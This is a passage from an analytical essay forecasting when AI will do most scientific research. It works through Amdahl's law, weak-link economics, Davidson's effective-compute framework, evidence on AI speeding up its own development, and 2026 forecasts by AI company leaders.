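The middle case is about 45 minutes in a week with 14.6 hours of research, and the range is 11 minutes to just over two hours. The developers of BACON guessed that finding laws in data takes 1 to 10 per cent of scientists' time, a similar range for a narrower task. Anthropic's median of 38 per cent for general models is about seven times the middle case. Most of the research work that AI could take over now therefore seems to need a large model, mainly because so much of it is reading, writing and programming.

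The share also varies widely between fields. It could be far above the 15 per cent average for someone who studies short algebraic equations and almost zero for someone who interviews patients.

The total depends most on the figure for data analysis. Changing that figure from the low to the high case, with the other assumptions at their middle values, raises the total from 3.4 to 8.9 per cent. The same change for gathering data raises the total from 4.1 to 7.5 per cent, and changing the share lost to set-up and checking raises it from 3.9 to 5.9 per cent.

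Set-up matters more than that last range suggests, because it also determines which problems are worth giving to a program. If language models made set-up so easy that all the high figures applied and people lost only a tenth of the savings, cheap search could take over nearly 18 per cent of research hours. The searches would still be cheap, but the whole system wouldn't be if we included the cost of training the language models.

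Better data on how scientists spend their time would narrow the range considerably. A survey could ask a few hundred scientists in different fields to keep a diary for a week, recording how much of their data analysis time goes to deciding what to try, trying it, and working out what the results mean. Cheap search could take over a lot of the trying, but little of the deciding or interpreting.

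## When will AI do most research, given this record?

Cheap search could take over only about 5 per cent of the hours that people now spend on research. For AI to do half of them, it would have to take over another 45 per cent by other means. Forecasters can draw three conclusions from the past sixty years of programs. One is that narrow systems will spread across research before anyone builds a general AI. Another is that the date depends on the tasks no program could do, because people stayed in charge through decades of automation. The third is that the speed of laboratory work will limit the speed of research once ideas take almost no effort to produce.

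### Could narrow systems take over first?

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-developed case that specialized systems could automate research. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, such as translating text or designing a machine part, rather than as one agent with its own goals. He called the end point comprehensive AI services.

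The argument starts from the premise that progress in AI will gradually automate all human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI will gradually automate those too, including the work of building new services. The collection of services can then grow until it covers everything, without a general agent at the centre.

The logic is sound, but the first step assumes the point that forecasters disagree about. The argument also doesn't establish whether the last tenth of the tasks will take one year or fifty. Drexler acknowledged one large gap, which was that automated search in 2019 still needed people to define the search space. Drexler expected that work to depend on human insight "for some time to come". The need for this set-up work kept DENDRAL and its successors confined to a few problems. A service that builds other services has to do this work, which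 none of the small systems could do.

Drexler didn't claim that the services would be cheap. His example, a translation service, could train on any amount of text and draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and engineering. Each service would have a narrow task but might need a very large model. If the services used only cheap search, they would automate only a few per cent of research.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, objects that the report neglected foundation models (large general models). Readers could get the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. Research agents instead use one general model to plan the work and call narrow programs when needed. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler revisited the idea in light of language models and still described general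 intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

Kosmos fits that description fairly well, since it writes small programs to analyse data and combines their results. Drexler was largely right about how the parts would fit together, but not about the order in which they would arrive. The general model came first and made the narrow programs easier to set up. Since 1965, narrow systems have not come to do most research without a general model.

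### How much can the remaining tasks slow everything down?

Suppose AI does a share s of the work on a project k times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − s) + s/k years. The speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does half the work of a one-year project ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

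| Share of the work AI does | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Almost instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while raising the automated share from 90 to 99 per cent can multiply it by ten. Science might therefore speed up only modestly until AI does nearly everything, and then very suddenly.

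The table also shows why checking time matters. If checking a piece of work takes a person a tenth as long as doing it, k can't be more than 10, however fast the machine is. Even 99 per cent automation then gives a speed-up of 9.2 instead of 100. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy, that growth is limited by the cost of human verification rather than the cost of automation.

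The economist Charles Jones uses the history of computing to make the same point, that even a very large k makes little difference when s is small. He notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). The US economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year over that period. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) attributes this to the fact that people still have to decide "what hypothesis to test".

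Economists call tasks like this weak links, because they limit the output of a whole process even when every other task is fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the US economy around them. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If machines do tasks that account for a share s of costs, and do them without limit, output rises by a factor of

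(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the result matches the last column of the table. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the weak links more restrictive. They estimate that unlimited automation of a third of the economy, roughly the share spent on cognitive work, would raise output by only 18 per cent.

This calculation assumes that everyone stays in their old jobs. If researchers moved to the remaining tasks when AI took over their work, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.3, automating half the work would then multiply output by 2.7 instead of 1.35. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can switch tasks. A biologist who no longer has to write scripts can design more experiments the same week, but a mathematician can't quickly learn to operate on mice.

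### Does a slow past mean a slow future?

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how quickly machines took over tasks. In American private business, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people fell by about a third every 25 years. At that pace, it would reach 10 per cent in about 2060. These figures are rough because the economists got their list of automated tasks from ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

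They simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. The paper is preliminary, and Agrawal and colleagues quote 19 per cent after 40 years from an earlier version. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the model produces it because nothing in the model limits growth once machines can do every essential task.

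In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. The economists' case explains the past well. A spreadsheet or a theorem prover did its own task faster, but people still had to do everything around it. The sixty-year record is weaker evidence than it looks about when AI will do most research, because the early programs couldn't even attempt the remaining tasks. DENDRAL, for example, had no way to choose a research question. General models can attempt nearly every task that a person does at a desk, and by the autumn of 2026 they were finding new constructions in mathematics that nobody had listed for them.

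Some of the most cautious estimates of AI's economic effects leave out research. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites Daron Acemoglu's upper bound of 0.66 per cent on the total productivity gain from AI over ten years. Agrawal and colleagues point out that Acemoglu deliberately excluded changes to science itself as unlikely within the decade. His figure is therefore not evidence that such changes won't happen.

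So the remaining tasks determine when AI will do most research, but the record doesn't show that this is far off. How long it takes depends on how much harder those tasks are than the ones AI can already do.

### How much harder are the last tasks?

Tom Davidson tried to measure this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His unit of difficulty was effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm learns as much with half as many operations, effective compute doubles without any new machines.

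Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20 per cent of them. With 2020 algorithms, the first would take 10^36 operations and the second 10^32. Davidson counts an AI as able to do a task if an organisation could profitably hand the task over to it after at most a year of adjustments.

The evidence for this gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would make the gap about 100,000-fold. The relation between brain size and intelligence suggested a gap closer to a hundredfold. Davidson considered anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

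To estimate the compute needed between 20 and 100 per cent of tasks, we can assume that every equal step in the share of tasks multiplies the compute by the same amount. Those 80 points take four tenfold increases, so each further 20 points takes ten times as much compute. AI that can do half of all tasks would then need 10^32 × 10^1.5, or about 3 × 10^33, operations. Davidson expected effective compute to grow about tenfold every two years, ignoring any help from AI itself. At that rate, AI would go from 20 to 50 per cent of tasks in three years and from 20 to 100 per cent in eight.

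If small programs can do 30 per cent of all tasks without any of this training, and those tasks are spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest, the trained AI only has to do another 20 per cent to bring the total to half. That is 29 per cent of the remaining tasks, which it can do after less than a year. The next table gives the results for several shares of tasks done by small programs. It counts years from when the trained AI could do 20 per cent of tasks alone, and assumes that the same pattern holds below 20 per cent.

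| Share small programs can do | 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 8 |
| 5% | −0.4 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 15% | −1.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 8 |
| 30% | Already reached | 0.9 | 6.6 | 8 |

If small specialized systems can automate a larger share of research, the early dates come sooner but the late ones barely change. The final date doesn't change at all, because the hardest task still takes 10^36 operations. If the share is 5 per cent, AI reaches the halfway point only three months sooner, and that date may not move at all if a trained AI would learn those tasks first anyway.

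Small programs could also bring forward the date when AI does most research by speeding up AI research itself. But if they do 5 per cent of that research, it goes only 1.05 times as fast, so eight years of progress would take about 7.6 years.

Davidson's full model adds the help that AI gives to its own development, which matters much more. With Davidson's best guesses, the time from 20 to 100 per cent falls to about five years. Across many runs with different assumptions, the median was 2.9 years, and 80 per cent of results were between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

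### What is wrong with the framework?

Davidson's percentages refer to cognitive tasks in the whole economy, weighted by their value in 2020. They include a plumber's thinking but not the physical work. An AI that can do 20 per cent of these tasks might be able to do 50 per cent of a theorist's job and 5 per cent of a field biologist's. The framework therefore gives a rough idea of how fast the automated share might grow, but not of when AI will do most research.

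Davidson lists several other limitations. The framework assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough even with the ideas of 2020, so that progress in algorithms only reduces the amount needed. It leaves out the supply of data, which was the most expensive part of AlphaFold 2. It also ignores delays between building an AI and using it.

The model's curve has a stranger problem, because it links the easy tasks to the hard ones. Suppose we learn that doing all tasks takes 1,000 times as much compute as we thought, but the requirement for 20 per cent of them hasn't changed. The model then lowers the requirement for the easiest 5 per cent by a factor of about 12, even though we've learned nothing new about those tasks, and investors start putting large sums into AI about two and a half years earlier.

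The growth rate also looks too low. Training compute alone has been growing about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts progress in AI software at three- to fourfold a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 15 to 20 each year, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in a little over three years instead of eight. But part of this growth comes from using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run, and Davidson points out that this can't continue indefinitely.

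Davidson has kept working on the economics of automated research. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 paper that Davidson wrote with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among the works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

### Will AI research go first?

Research on AI itself is an obvious candidate for early automation because its experiments are computations. A program can run the test and read the result, with no need to grow yeast or purify a compound.

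These tests take a lot of computation, though. Suppose a small training run to test a new method takes 10^22 operations, 10,000 times the limit for cheap search. A company with 100,000 processors that each do 4 × 10^14 operations a second could complete about 350 such runs a day. If an idea's value only becomes clear in a run of 10^24 operations, the same machines can test three or four ideas a day. A large team of AI researchers could easily produce more ideas than that.

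Davidson estimated that AI software becomes about 2.4 times as efficient each time the total research done so far doubles. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and more efficient software let those chips run proportionally more AI researchers, each doubling of the total would take about 16 per cent less time than the one before, so progress would keep accelerating. If a doubling of research made software less than twice as efficient, each doubling would take longer than the last and progress would slow down.

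Epoch AI concluded from its earlier estimates that such a runaway process is about as likely as not if progress depends only on researchers' effort. It considers that assumption unrealistic because ideas have to be tested. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines is about 0.7. If the same held for ideas and experiments in AI research, and each accounted for half the cost, an unlimited supply of ideas would speed up progress only about fivefold, because the lack of experiments would prevent any further speedup. Epoch AI says that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

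AI research has one advantage over biology. When software becomes more efficient, the next experiment takes fewer operations, while biologists who learn more about yeast still have to wait just as long for it to grow.

### Has AI research already sped up?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of its models. This measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

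We would expect this if AI had started to speed up its own development, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The numbers are consistent with this. Loss has fallen by about 0.12 on the faster trend since February. Averaged over those months and the two lost years, that is 0.04 a year, about twice the old rate, but the old rate would have been higher without the two lost years. So we can't yet tell from the data how much of the acceleration came from AI.

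Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful for research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and warned that loss excludes the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

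Most other measures also show a speed-up, but an earlier one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. The exception was a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. That fits the rest of the record, in which programs improve fastest where they can get plenty of feedback.

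METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tests them directly for skills used in AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore be unable to tell from tests when AI starts doing most research.

### Do experiments set the pace?

Suppose a biology project takes 10 months of thinking, reading and analysis and 20 months of experiments. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would take 20 months instead of 30, which is only 1.5 times as fast. Some scientists may already be in this situation, since they report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

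But the time spent on experiments can shrink too. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to halve their number, the project takes 10 months and is three times as fast. A self-driving laboratory might shorten it further by running many experiments in parallel. The project still can't be shorter than its longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before. For example, if three generations of mice have to grow up one after another, better ideas and more cages won't shorten the time that takes.

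AI may do most of the research even if experiments keep science slow. In the 30-month project, AI could take over every hour of thinking and analysis, and the results would still arrive only 1.5 times as fast.

Epoch AI expects AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, because research includes physical work. It looked at 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one can. The other four include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and directing studies.

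Some of this evidence is out of date. Epoch AI listed long projects and the use of ordinary software among the obstacles, and research agents now handle both. Its argument is also about replacing researchers completely, but AI can do most of the work without doing all of it. SciNet estimates that gathering data takes less than a third of research time, so even if AI gathered no data, it could do half of all research by doing over 70 per cent of the rest.

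Seventy per cent is still a lot, because the rest includes deciding what to study and working out what the results mean. In some fields, people may find it easier to have robots do the lab work than to trust an AI with those decisions.

### What do the forecasts of 2026 imply?

The leaders of AI companies expect very capable systems soon. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 per cent and provisionally estimated it at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. Typical people don't do research,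 so Hassabis's standard is closer to what science needs.

Lorica reports a narrower prediction from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI published its loss figures, even though this helps competitors, because the industry urgently needs shared safety measures. OpenAI would have less reason to publish the figures if it expected slow progress.

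| Forecast | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Better than even chance of "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Pachocki | A possible burst of advances in training algorithms | From 2027 |
| Davidson, in 2023 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks (median) | 2043 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | The last weak links disappear | Shortly before 2060 |

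AI company leaders have forecast AI progress better than their incentive to sound optimistic would suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months.

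Stretching Hassabis's two to three years in the same way gives anywhere from 2028 to 2035. Todd drew this rule from only 18 months of data, so extending it that far is uncertain. Many of the forecasts were also about benchmarks, which have clear answers, unlike much research.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan centre their forecast on this difference. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that a machine can verify and on open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities.

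The record supports the claim that there is a chasm in AI's abilities. General models proved famous conjectures when a proof checker could check their work, while about four in ten of Kosmos's interpretations were wrong. But the gap can widen even as AI improves at both kinds of work. To do most research, a program needs to choose questions only as well as the people who choose them now, even if it is much better at proving theorems.

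Their point about organizations matters most for the gap between what AI could do and what it does. Anthropic's median estimate is that AI could already do 38 per cent of research hours, 12 points short of half. On the scale derived from Davidson's guesses, gaining 12 points takes a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about six months at the recent rate. Six months is probably too short, since Davidson's scale wasn't made for research and the next 12 points are likely to include more open-ended work. But even if each point takes five times as much additional compute as it does on this scale, the delay is only a matter of years.

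A reasonable guess is therefore that AI will be able to do the work that takes up more than half of today's research hours between 2027 and 2031, and will actually be doing it several years later. When that happens depends on things that more computation doesn't fix, such as how long people take to trust the results and who is responsible when they are wrong. Mathematics and AI research should reach this level well before the average field because their tests run on computers, whereas archaeologists will still have to dig.
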